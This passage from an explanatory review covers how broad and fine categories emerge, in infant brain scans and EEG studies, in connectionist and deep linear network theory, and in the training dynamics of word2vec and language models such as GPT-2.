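| each picture from all the others | 0.169 | 0.229 | 0.271 |

At two months, the infants' patterns also reflected basic categories, about as strongly as they reflected the split between animate and inanimate things. The two measures overlap, because two pictures of cats are also two pictures of animals. But a rough calculation from the number of pictures in each group shows that the overlap is too small to explain the result, so the patterns must also contain finer distinctions. If they reflected only the broad split, a correlation of 0.198 with that split would produce a correlation of no more than about 0.06 with the 12 basic categories.

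Older infants move less, which could make their categories look clearer. O'Doherty and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on smaller groups with similar amounts of movement, and their main findings held.

The choice of pictures matters more, because the researchers tested a larger set on adults and kept the pictures that produced the strongest and most distinct responses. Other pictures might not separate as well. The rubber duck also grouped with the animals at every age, including in adults. This region may therefore respond to whether something looks like an animal, and controlling for size, elongation, colour and compactness wouldn't remove the effect of a face or a beak. This split also differs from the first one in Rumelhart's network, because here the trees and fences both count as inanimate.

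The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a nearby region on the side of the brain, distinguishes the same categories in adults. In infants, O'Doherty and colleagues found no sign that it distinguished categories, or animate from inanimate things, even at nine months. Categories therefore don't appear in every visual region at once, and a method that mostly picks up activity from the side of the brain could miss categories already present on its underside.

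The scans don't show whether infants learned these distinctions. An image network trained on photographs matched the infants' patterns better than an untrained one, so seeing images could in principle produce the distinctions. But the infants had only two months of blurry vision to learn from, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that infants may begin with some readiness to distinguish categories and refine it by learning.

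### Broad and specific categories in EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Peykarjou and colleagues used it to test whether 69 infants aged 4, 7 or 11 months distinguished living from non-living things. They showed six pictures a second, with every fifth picture from the other category, such as a piece of furniture after four animals. The infants' brains would respond to the pictures six times a second, and if they distinguished the categories, they would also respond to every fifth picture, or 1.2 times a second.

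The infants' brains responded at this slower rhythm. Over the back of the head, the response averaged 0.32 microvolts for intact pictures and 0.09 for scrambled versions, which kept simple visual properties such as contrast but destroyed the shapes. Peykarjou and colleagues found no evidence that the response changed between 4 and 11 months, although fewer than half of the infants individually showed a reliable response.

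They contrast this with an earlier study that used the same method to test a narrower distinction, between animals and furniture. Infants responded to intact pictures from four months, but this response wasn't reliably stronger than their response to scrambled pictures until 11 months. This fits a development from broad to fine, but animals and furniture are both superordinate categories, so neither study tested a distinction as fine as cats against dogs.

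Yan and colleagues tested more specific categories in 45 infants between 3 and 15 months old, some of them more than once. The pictures showed faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars. Every fifth picture came from one chosen category, and the rest were a random mixture of the other four. Faces produced a reliable response at 4 to 6 months but not at 3 to 4 months. Limbs, corridors and characters did not produce one until 6 to 8 months. Cars produced a weak response in the youngest group.

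If infants' brains distinguished only animate from inanimate things, faces and limbs should have produced responses at the same age. The earlier response to faces must reflect something more specific, and it may also reflect practice. Yan and colleagues cite head-camera recordings in which faces take up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months and hands less than a tenth. How often infants see things could therefore affect which specific categories come first, however broad categories develop.

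These two studies suggest that infants distinguish living from non-living things by 4 months and limbs or corridors a few months later. But the studies used different pictures and a different mixture of categories, and failing to detect a response at one age doesn't show that infants don't make the distinction. The scans detected basic categories at 2 months, before EEG detected faces. O'Doherty and colleagues think the later changes in EEG may come from the slow-maturing regions on the side of the brain.

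### What the infant brain evidence implies for the order

In brain scans of two-month-old infants, the ventral visual cortex already separates basic categories about as well as it separates animate from inanimate things. This is evidence against a strict sequence in which infants have no finer categories until the broad ones are in place.

These results fit better with a weaker claim, that infants have a rough version of both levels early on and that the broad split then sharpens most. Between two and nine months, the correlation for animacy nearly tripled, while the one for individual pictures rose by about a third. This difference in growth doesn't match the order in Rumelhart's network, where the broad split is well developed before the finer ones appear.

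The difference may come from the inputs each learner receives. The inputs to Rumelhart's network are all equally different from one another, but an infant sees images in which two cats already look alike. Infants could therefore group things into basic kinds by appearance before learning anything about what cats do, and could still learn broad categories first when they learn about behaviour and hidden properties. Scans of infants looking at still pictures can't separate these possibilities.

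### How a network can learn "bird" before "animal"

Rogers and McClelland also had to explain children's early words. They had to show that one network could form broad categories first and still learn basic-level names before more general ones.

Rogers and McClelland first checked how often children hear each kind of name. Rosch and colleagues had argued that frequency couldn't explain the order in which children learn names, because some general names are more common than basic ones, but their word counts came from written documents. Rogers and McClelland instead counted words in recordings of two mothers talking to their children, Adam and Sarah. In every category they examined, the most common basic names were more frequent than the general name. Apart from "animal", the mothers rarely or never used general names. Of 40 specific names for plants and animals, such as "oak" and "robin",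 only three appeared in the recordings, and those were rare.

In Simulation 5.1, Rogers and McClelland trained the 21-item version of the network, which covers plants and animals, using each basic name three times as often as each general or specific name. They determined its answers by the same rule as in their dementia simulation. The network gave no names after 200 epochs. After 2,000, it gave the basic name for each of the 16 trees, flowers, birds and fish, and after 8,000 it gave the specific name for all 16. Yet its representations had still developed from broad to fine, as before. At epoch 400, they separated plants from animals but did not yet clearly separate finer groups.

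A network can produce the name "bird" before "animal" even though it separated animals from plants first. So children's first words may be a poor guide to the order in which they form categories.

Simulation 5.2 made all names equally frequent. Basic-level names then had only a slight advantage, which had almost disappeared by epoch 2,000, so most of the effect in Simulation 5.1 came from frequency. The order in which the network learned an item's names also depended on how typical the item was. The network learned "bird" before "sparrow" for the sparrow, but "penguin" before "bird" for the penguin, because the penguin has less in common with the other birds. For a time it applied "bird" to every bird except the penguin and "tree" to every tree except the pine. Young children make similar mistakes, such as denying that a football is a ball.

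In Simulation 5.3, names stayed equally frequent, and Rogers and McClelland changed which properties the items shared.

| Properties in the training facts | Names the network learned fastest |
|---|---|
| the original set | basic, by a small margin |
| only those that separate plants from animals | general |
| only those that separate the middle-level groups, such as birds and fish | basic |
| assigned at random | specific |

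When birds have similar representations, learning to call the robin "bird" also helps with naming the canary, but learning to call the robin "robin" interferes. The basic-level name "bird" benefits most when birds resemble one another and differ from fish, the two conditions that Rosch and colleagues identified.

O'Connor and colleagues describe another difference between basic and broader names in a network that learns to connect words with properties. The word "hammer" always goes with the same properties, but "tool" goes with a hammer's properties in one lesson and a wrench's in another. This should make basic names easier to learn, although real hammers vary more than those in the training set.

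Rogers and McClelland regard frequency as partly a result of the same process. Basic names come to mind easily, so parents use them more often, which gives children more practice with them. They tested expertise in Simulation 5.5 by training the network more often on birds or on fish. The network separated the items in the group it saw more often more finely, and the advantage of basic names shrank, as it does in human experts.

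The simulations explain how early basic names and early broad categories can coexist, but they don't establish that both occur in children. The network can learn any of the three kinds of name first, depending on the properties and frequencies that the researchers choose. Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that they don't know how often infants encounter properties shared by all animals. If infants rarely encounter these properties, they should separate the middle-level groups sooner, and the order in which they form representations could change along with the order in which they learn names.

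### When the basic level has the larger singular value

Saxe and colleagues worked out this possibility mathematically for their linear network, in which splits with larger singular values develop sooner. As in the earlier examples, the singular value is the square root of a multiplier. That multiplier is the sum of one item's similarities to the items in its own category, minus the sum of its similarities to those in a neighbouring category.

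Suppose there are two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they agree on every property, 0 if they agree on half, and a negative similarity if they agree on fewer than half. Let the two members of each pair have a similarity of 0.6, and let any animal and any plant have a similarity of 0. If b is the similarity between a bird and a fish, and also between a tree and a flower, the multipliers are:

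plants from animals: 1 + 0.6 + 2b − 4(0) = 1.6 + 2b

birds from fish, trees from flowers: 1 + 0.6 − 2b = 1.6 − 2b

| Split | b = 0.3 | b = 0 | b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants from animals | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| birds from fish, trees from flowers | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| one bird from the other | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When b is 0.3, the network learns the broad split first, and when b is 0, it learns both splits together. When b is −0.3, a bird and a fish agree on only 35% of their properties, and the network learns to separate them about one and a half times as fast as it separates plants from animals. It still learns to tell one bird from the other last.

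Saxe and colleagues say that the basic level can come first if neighbouring categories have a strong enough negative similarity. The calculation gives a more general rule for a regular tree of categories. If an animal and a plant have a similarity of a instead of 0, and a bird and a fish have a similarity of b, the multiplier for the broad split exceeds the one for the basic split by 4(b − a). The basic split therefore comes first only if a bird is less like a fish than like a tree.

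The members of some superordinate categories may have little in common. Birds and fish both have eyes and move by themselves, but a chair may have no more in common with a lamp, which is also furniture, than with a car. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect children to learn every superordinate category early.

The calculation also separates the two conditions that Rosch and colleagues emphasised. The similarity of 0.6 within each pair adds equally to both multipliers, so resemblance among birds can't put the basic split ahead of the broad one; only the difference between birds and fish can. All of this assumes that the learner meets every item equally often, which isn't true of a child who lives with a dog and seldom sees a fish.

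### Testing both levels in the same infants

The most direct test would follow the same infants from about two months to a year and measure both levels with one method. Researchers could adapt the EEG task so that every fifth picture in a stream of cats was sometimes a dog and sometimes an inanimate object. The object would have to look as different from the cats as the dogs did, perhaps a soft, four-legged footstool. Researchers could check this match using pictures blurred to approximate infant vision, and use many examples so that no single feature distinguished the categories.

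If the response to the object appeared before the response to the dog, visual difference couldn't explain why the broad distinction came first. If the response to the dog appeared first, or both appeared together, progressive differentiation would be wrong about this part of infancy. The researchers would also need to record which animals the infants saw at home, because an infant with a pet dog might learn the category "dog" unusually early.

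O'Doherty and colleagues scanned some of the same infants at two and nine months, but individual scans were too noisy to track how each infant changed. Among the 38 infants with enough data, an infant's pattern at two months was no closer to their own pattern at nine months than to another infant's. For now, researchers would have to compare the same group's averages at each age, which could show the usual order but not whether every infant follows it.

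## When a network does not learn from broad to fine

The proof that a deep linear network learns broad distinctions before fine ones assumes small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs, equal exposure to every item and linear units. Few real learners meet all four conditions.

### Starting with larger weights

In the four-item table of the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the animal–plant mode has a singular value of 1.73. The growth formula gives very different curves for this mode for starting values of 0.001 and 1.

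| Time | Strength if started at 0.001 | Strength if started at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.5τ | 0.006 | 1.53 |
| 1.0τ | 0.03 | 1.69 |
| 1.5τ | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| 2.0τ | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| 2.5τ | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| 3.0τ | 1.64 | 1.73 |

A mode grows fastest at half its final strength, which is 0.87 here. The mode that starts at 1 is already past that point, so it has no slow beginning. The stages depend on slow beginnings, because that is when a strong mode gets far ahead of a weak one. Without them, all the modes change at once and the stages become less distinct.

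The example is favorable to large weights, because a strength of 1 means that the network already has more than half of the right answer. Large random weights usually give each item an arbitrary mixture of properties, which training has to remove. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the equations for a wide range of such starting points, assuming uncorrelated inputs and layers whose weights balance each other. In a network with two inputs and two outputs, they found that medium-sized starting weights could mistakenly link one mode's items to the other mode's properties, and that this link grew for a while before it disappeared. With small starting weights, the link stayed close to zero, which is why the simpler theory can treat the modes as independent.

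### Rich and lazy learning

Researchers call learning "rich" when a network's representations change to fit the task, often in stages, and "lazy" when they barely change. Lazy learning occurs when the weights are so large, or the layers so wide, that a tiny relative change in each weight can correct the outputs. The hidden layer then works like a fixed set of random features. The error falls quickly and smoothly, much as it does in a network with no hidden layer.

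Large weights in only one layer can also remove the stages. Suppose each mode has a strength of 10 in the second layer and almost 0 in the first. The first layer then has to reach only 0.173 to complete the animal–plant mode, because 0.173 × 10 is 1.73, and 0.1 to complete the bird–fish mode. The second layer hardly changes, and it multiplies the error for both modes by 10, so both complete the same fraction of their growth at any moment. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proved the general result for linear networks. As the difference between the layers increases, each mode's S-shaped curve turns into an exponential one whose speed doesn't depend on the singular value.

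They also found that the layer with small starting weights still learns the structure of the task, while the layer with large ones does not. This affects how the network generalizes. They trained a network on a hierarchy of living things, then taught it a new property of one item. The network extended the property to related items if the large weights were in the second layer, but not if they were in the first. Dominé and colleagues note that in nonlinear networks, large weights in the second layer can instead produce rapid rich learning.

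A trained network's representations may therefore say little about the order in which it learned. Braun and colleagues trained linear networks on eight living things from three kinds of starting weights:

| Starting weights | How the error fell | Final representations |
|---|---|---|
| small and random | slowly, in steps | matched the hierarchy |
| large and random | quickly and smoothly | did not match it |
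| large and balanced between layers | quickly and smoothly | matched the hierarchy |

All three networks ended with the same correct answers. The third also ended with the representations expected from progressive differentiation, but without going through the stages. To find out whether a network learned broad categories first, researchers have to look at it during training.

Starting weights can also contain earlier learning. When Braun and colleagues swapped the properties of the two fish in a trained network's task, relearning was extremely slow. The mode that separated the fish had to change sign, but a mode's rate of change depends on its strength, so the change slowed as the strength approached zero. Under the exact equations it would have stopped there, but small numerical errors in the simulation eventually pushed it past zero. The trained network also learned a new, colour-based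 hierarchy of the same items no faster than a network that started from random weights of similar size.

### When items look alike

Saxe and colleagues allowed for items that resemble one another, if the resemblances line up with the modes. How fast the network learns a mode then depends on the mode's singular value in the property table multiplied by the square root of how much the inputs vary along that mode. This follows from the growth formula in Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*.

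The table applies the formula to the four items, using invented similarities in appearance. A similarity of 0 means the inputs are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The properties are the same in every row, and each mode starts at 0.001.

| Similarities in appearance | Animal–plant: half strength | Bird–fish: half strength |
|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 2.15τ | 3.45τ |
| 0.5 between the two animals and between the two plants, otherwise 0 | 1.71τ | 5.13τ |
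| 0.4 between each animal and each plant, otherwise 0 | 5.33τ | 3.45τ |

In the second row, appearance matches the broad categories. The network learns the broad split sooner and the fine one later, so the stages are further apart. In the third row, animals look more like plants than like each other, and the network learns the fine split before the broad one.

Saxe and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a network has to output the difference between a rectangle's width and height. If width and height tend to rise and fall together, most of the rectangles are nearly square. The difference is then only a small part of the network's input, so training takes longer.

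If the similarities in appearance do not align with the modes, the modes generally do not grow independently, and there is no simple formula for how each one grows. Researchers then have to run the network to find out what it learns first.

### The average answer before any category

A network may give every item the same answer before it separates any categories. Rubruck and colleagues studied this stage, in which the network reaches the "optimal constant solution", the best answer it can give while ignoring the input. For squared error, this is the average of all the targets, so in the four-item example the network would give both the oak and the canary a value of 0.25 for flying.

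In a linear network the common mode produces this average, but it doesn't always come first. If we remove "can grow" from the four-item table, the common mode and the animal–plant mode both have a singular value of 1.73, and the network learns them together. Most networks have biases, which are adjustable numbers that units add to their totals whatever the input. A bias on the hidden units works like an extra input unit that is always on. It gives all the items something in common, which speeds up only the common mode. That mode now reaches half strength at 0.86τ instead of 2.15τ. At 1.3τ the network has learned 97% of the average and only 5% of the difference between animals and plants.

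Rubruck and colleagues proved that the common mode must be the strongest if all the similarities between items are positive and every item has the same total similarity to the others, both in its inputs and in its properties. Biases have this effect even when they start at zero. They also found the same early stage in convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, trained on a hierarchy of labels for handwritten digits.

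These image networks went through the stage even without biases, probably because pictures of digits resemble one another, which has the same effect as an input that is always on. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues moved each kind of digit to its own part of a larger picture, so that different kinds no longer overlapped. The early pull towards the average disappeared.

Ten people also practised a version of the task for about an hour a day over three days, learning which three plants went with each of eight planets. Some plants belonged to several planets and others to only one. Early on, the participants too often chose the most widely shared plants for planets where those plants didn't belong, as a learner relying on averages would. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but made the same kind of error.

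Rubruck and colleagues point out that they can't tell from the experiment whether the error came from something like a bias or from resemblances among the stimuli. Participants might also have noticed which plants were often correct and guessed them on purpose, since they earned a bonus for every correct first choice. And because the participants were adults who already knew many categories, their errors are only indirect evidence about how infants begin.

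### Seeing some items more often

The linear theory uses averages over all the lessons in an epoch, so an item that appears more often has more influence. Suppose the network sees each animal three times as often as each plant, while the total number of lessons stays the same. The bird–fish mode then has a singular value of 1.5, and the tree–flower mode has a singular value of 0.5. They reach half strength at 2.30τ and 6.91τ respectively, whereas with equal exposure both would reach it at 3.45τ.

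The network therefore learns distinctions at the same level of the hierarchy at different times. It can separate birds from fish long before trees from flowers, much as Rogers and McClelland's simulated experts made finer distinctions among the things they saw most. The two broader modes also mix, so the simple formula no longer applies to them.

### Nonlinear units

If every weight in a deep linear network were exactly zero, no mode could grow, and the network would keep giving wrong answers. This point is a saddle, where the slope of the error is zero but moving away in some directions would lower the error. A network that starts near this saddle stays there for a while, then usually leaves by learning its strongest mode. That takes it close to another saddle, where it stays for a while before learning the next mode. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

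*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the idea to networks with nonlinear units, to convolutional networks and to attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. It measured simplicity by the number of components a network effectively uses, such as hidden units or attention heads.

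A large network can act like a small one for part of its training. This follows from two proven general results. First, for any point at which a small network stops learning, a larger network has a corresponding point where it gives the same answers. Second, if two units have identical weights, training changes them identically, so they keep behaving as one unit.

These results show that training could follow a stage-by-stage route, but not that it will. To study whether it does, Zhang and colleagues analysed two kinds of network with one hidden layer, using approximations that hold near a saddle. They call their argument for the complete route heuristic. For deeper networks, they have simulations and a conjecture.

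Linear networks learn in stages because of differences between singular values. In networks where a unit's response depends on the square of its weights, including a simplified form of attention, the stages come from small initial differences between units. For example, if each unit grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength, and two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

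Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by making all the singular values equal. The linear network then learned everything in one stage, but the attention network still learned in stages. Adding units shortened the attention network's plateaus and had little effect on the linear network's. An error curve that falls in steps is therefore not enough to show that a network is learning a hierarchy in its data from broad to fine.

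They also found that learning in stages doesn't always require small starting weights. A linear network that started with large weights still learned in stages, as long as those weights contained only a few components. Its error dropped immediately, and the plateaus came later.

Other proofs cover parts of the process:

- *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that networks with one hidden layer learn a certain class of functions step by step, given random inputs of a particular kind and some technical conditions on training. Its more general law is a conjecture.
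- *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* concerns deep networks whose units output zero unless their total input is positive. It shows that the best route away from the first saddle favours one component in the deeper layers, but only suggests that a series of further saddles follows.
- Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved how long the first plateau lasts for networks with smooth nonlinear units. If three layers start with small weights, making those weights ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. With four such layers it becomes about a hundred times longer.

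Rawal and DeWeese also found that their networks could learn several features of the task together when leaving the first plateau, instead of one at a time. But these networks had a single output. Progressive differentiation depends on patterns across many properties, so this result doesn't rule it out in a network that has to learn all those properties.

This theory is harder to apply to Rumelhart's network. Zhang and colleagues found that networks using tanh, an S-shaped function much like the logistic function in Rumelhart's network, begin by learning one component but don't necessarily approach a second saddle. Rumelhart's network may therefore separate plants from animals first without moving from saddle to saddle. The evidence that it learns broad distinctions before fine ones still comes from simulations.

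## The order in which language models learn categories

Rumelhart's network learned from a table that someone had filled in with facts such as "canaries fly" and "salmon swim." A language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, so any category it forms has to come from where words appear. Grammar and topic also affect which word comes next, and a model may learn them before it learns anything about plants and animals.

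Researchers can follow the order of learning in models whose developers have published checkpoints. The results so far conflict, partly because studies use different definitions of a broad distinction.

### How text can replace the table

Imagine a text made of sentences that begin "The organism that can fly is" and end with the name of a bird. Such a text contains the same facts as Rumelhart's table, except that the property comes first and the item is the word to predict. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used sentences like these to show how a table can be implicit in text. Their table has a column for each word and a row for each context, meaning the words so far. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each context's average from its entries. For the canary,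 salmon, oak and rose, part of the result looks like this:

| "The organism that ... is" | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can move | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| can fly | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| has bark | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Subtracting the averages removes the common mode, because a context that fits every word doesn't help choose between them. The other modes and their singular values stay the same.

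The model scores words without ever building this table. It turns each context into a list of numbers (a vector), keeps another vector for each word, and scores a word by multiplying the two vectors. These two sets of vectors correspond to the two layers of weights in a deep linear network. Zhao and Thrampoulidis showed that if the context vectors can take any values and training reduces the squared error, learning follows the equations of Saxe and colleagues. If the starting weights are also small, the model learns stronger modes sooner.

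Real language models differ from this in two ways. They are trained to reduce cross-entropy, an error that depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have only simulations for that case. Their account of the trained vectors also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, while those in real models have far fewer.

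In one of their simulations, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models, on sentences about plants and animals in the form above. By epoch 20 it could distinguish contexts that fit any animal from contexts that fit any plant. It learned narrower groups, such as things that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. The researchers wrote the hierarchy into the sentences, so this mainly shows that broad categories still come first when the task changes from listing properties to predicting a word.

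Another simulation had no hierarchy. Two of its four possible answers each fitted many contexts, and the other two fitted only one each. The model first gave the same common answer in every context. By step 13 it had begun to separate the two common answers, and by step 30 it had begun to recognise the rare ones, though it confused them with each other until later. A frequent answer has a large singular value, as a broad category does, so a model might learn a broad category early only because its words are common.

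The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from simple children's stories and from Wikipedia articles. Most single modes didn't match any recognisable category. Combinations of the five to seven strongest modes did, but these were mostly categories such as past-tense verbs, proper names, prepositions and numbers. The researchers put this down to short contexts and a limited sample, and they found more categories based on meaning in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Even so, if the strongest distinctions in text are grammatical, language models may learn many of them before they learn to separate plants from animals.

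Researchers already knew that ordinary speech contains a usable hierarchy. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) responded to critics who said Rogers and McClelland's training facts were too neat to resemble what children hear. They trained networks to predict the next word in about five million words of speech to children under four. A test on 720 nouns from 29 categories indicated that the networks had learned hierarchical groupings. A simpler method called skip-gram, trained on the same speech, grouped words more by theme, which would put "dog" nearer to "leash" than to "cat".

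### Word2vec learns one pattern at a time

Skip-gram belongs to word2vec, a family of methods that give each word one vector and adjust the vectors until words that often occur near each other have similar ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a formula for how a slightly simplified version learns. In their version, training fits the word vectors to a table with the same words along both sides. The entry for words i and j is

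M<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / ½(P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)

Here P<sub>ij</sub> is how often the two words occur near each other, and P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub> is how often they would do so by chance. The entry is 0 if the two frequencies are equal, 1 if the first is three times the second, and −2 if the words never occur near each other.

This table also splits into modes. The model has to produce each mode by multiplying the word vectors by one another, so a mode's growth depends on how much of it the vectors already contain, as in a deep linear network. Starting from a small strength a₀, a mode with final strength λ reaches half of it at time

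t = (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀)

The model therefore learns the modes one after another, strongest first. Karkada and colleagues needed no assumption about how the data are correlated, whereas Saxe and colleagues had assumed uncorrelated inputs. The formula assumes very small starting weights, but it also closely matched training runs that started with word2vec's usual, larger weights. The simplified model was a good substitute for word2vec, solving 65.1% of a standard set of word analogies after training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

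This is the clearest case of stage-by-stage learning from natural text, but the early stages don't follow a taxonomy. The words closest to the strongest mode were names such as Jones, Scott and Frank. Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "adjacent" and "located". Karkada and colleagues interpret these modes as biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. A model that learns the strongest pattern first learns whatever divides its training text most, which in an encyclopedia is topic.

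A distinction that people find natural can also be spread over several modes. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, involves a few strong modes and many weak ones. The model learns it piece by piece, and the later pieces can add more noise than information.

### A broad-to-fine arrangement in finished models

Taxonomy does appear if one looks only at words that belong to it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) takes such words from WordNet, a database that connects nouns by "is a" links, as Quillian's tree does. It finds that words fewer links apart tend to occur together more often. On the paper's fitted curve, the average entry in the co-occurrence table is 0.57 for words one link apart (bird and animal), 0.17 for two links (bird and fish) and 0.01 for four (bird and tree).

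They proved that, in a regular tree where every category divides in two, the strongest mode has the same sign for every word if co-occurrence is always positive and always falls with distance. Under the same conditions, the strongest of the modes that split the tree separates its two main branches, and the leading mode for each smaller branch is no stronger than the one for the branch containing it.

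Seven words are enough to show this: organism, plant, animal, tree, flower, bird and fish. The middle column below comes from applying the fitted curve to them. The last column shows when a word2vec-like model would learn each mode, according to Karkada and colleagues' formula, if its vocabulary were only these seven words and each mode started at a strength of 0.001.

| Mode | Strength | Time to half strength |
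|---|---|---|
| common to all seven words | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| plants from animals | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| birds from fish, trees from flowers | 1.80 | 4.16 |

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. They compared the predicted modes with those of word2vec vectors and of the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score possible next words. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words.

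Nava and Wyart didn't track a model as it learned in either comparison. They calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence table and took Gemma's from the finished model. When they write that the leading modes "first" separate broad branches, they mean these modes are the strongest. The final arrangement of a model's vectors can't establish the order in which it learned the categories, since Braun and colleagues' network with large balanced weights reached the full hierarchy without going through the stages.

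This implies a learning order only if models learn stronger modes sooner. Karkada and colleagues show this for word2vec-like models, which makes the last column of the table possible. But a real model learns its whole vocabulary at once. The split between plants and animals may be a single clean mode in a vocabulary of seven words and still be spread over dozens of modes in one of 10,000, as the difference between "went" and "going" is. For Gemma, we lack evidence that stronger modes are learned sooner, and Nava and Wyart say that the training of transformers remains a challenge for their theory. The direct way to test this would be to repeat their measurement at successive checkpoints of one model.

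Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for WordNet's distances in the internal activity of a model from Pythia, a set of language models with published checkpoints. Two dimensions were enough to place the largest categories, and smaller ones needed more. This result also describes a finished model, so it doesn't show which categories the model learned first. The researchers did follow a model through training, but they used a single score for the whole of WordNet, which can't show whether the broad categories came first.

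### Verb classes in GPT-2

The most direct evidence about timing concerns verbs. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed the smallest GPT-2 model through 450 checkpoints covering 400,000 training steps, to find out whether it learns a pattern for a whole class of verbs at once or learns verbs one by one and generalises later. Linguists disagree about which way children learn.

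Jian and Manning used four classes of verb in two pairs. The first pair is datives, such as "give" and "sell", and motion verbs, such as "go" and "walk". Both can come before "to the", but the phrase usually introduces a recipient after a dative and a place after a motion verb. The second pair is reciprocals, such as "speak" and "meet", and verbs like "spray" and "load", all of which can come before "with the". Because the preposition is the same within each pair, any difference in what the model predicts next must come from the verb or the rest of the sentence. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions over many real sentences.

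To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

D(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "give", 0.7 and 0.3 after "sell", and 0.2 and 0.8 after "walk". The divergence is then 0.01 bits between "give" and "sell" and 0.28 bits between "give" and "walk". Early in training, the verb makes almost no difference to the predictions, so every divergence is close to 0. The divergence can't go below 0, which makes it easy to see when a distinction begins.

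Jian and Manning measured learning about individual verbs by the average divergence between a verb and the others in its class. They measured learning about classes by the share of verbs that differed significantly more from the opposite class than from their own. Datives and motion verbs separated as classes about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ. In the other pair of classes, both kinds of difference began at the same time. The difference between classes peaked at step 3,000 in the first pair and step 1,000 in the second, while verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

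To check that their measures could detect the opposite order, they built a learner that counts which words occur near each verb. As it read more text, its verbs first differed individually and only later formed classes. Rogers and McClelland's argument about shared weights would explain why GPT-2 behaved differently. The counting learner keeps a separate record for each verb, so nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell". In GPT-2 all the verbs use the same weights, so weight changes that suit a whole class add up.

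The lead of 50 steps is weaker evidence than the absence of any lead for individual verbs, because a large difference becomes detectable sooner than a small one even if both grow at the same proportional rate. For example, in a shallow network, which has no stages, the animal–plant mode of the four-item table reaches a strength of 0.1 at 0.06τ and the bird–fish mode at 0.11τ. Verbs differ more between classes than within them, so almost any learner with shared weights should show some lead for the classes.

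Jian and Manning also found a limit to how broadly GPT-2 generalises. In "the person that they sold the land to", nothing follows "to", because "the person" already fills that role. The same rule applies to every verb, so a learner that always began with the broadest pattern should acquire it for all verbs together. GPT-2 learned it at around step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for datives. It learned the rule for one class of verbs at a time, rather than for each verb separately or for all verbs at once.

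Across three training runs, the model learned which verbs take an object before step 100, the verb classes after step 100, and this last rule around step 1,000 or later. Jian and Manning note that this order may reflect how common each construction is. Evanson (2023), in *Language acquisition*, had found a similar order with less distinct stages. In the 48 GPT-2 models tested, the skills mastered last had been improving since the first steps of training. That study measured learning by scores on language tests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

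### Single words before shared meanings

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the reverse order in a Japanese–English language model with 1.8 billion weights. At each of six checkpoints, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of 32 "features" chosen from a set of 32,768. They then read the texts that activated each of the first 100 features and sorted the features by hand.

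Some features responded to a single token, such as the English word "known" or the Japanese word for equipment. Others responded to one meaning in different words, such as "cat" in English and Japanese, or to related meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". Early in training, most features had no clear meaning. Single-token features became more common until the middle of training, and features for shared or related meanings increased after that. By the end, one feature responded to passages defining a term and another to descriptions of a substance's colour or smell, in either language.

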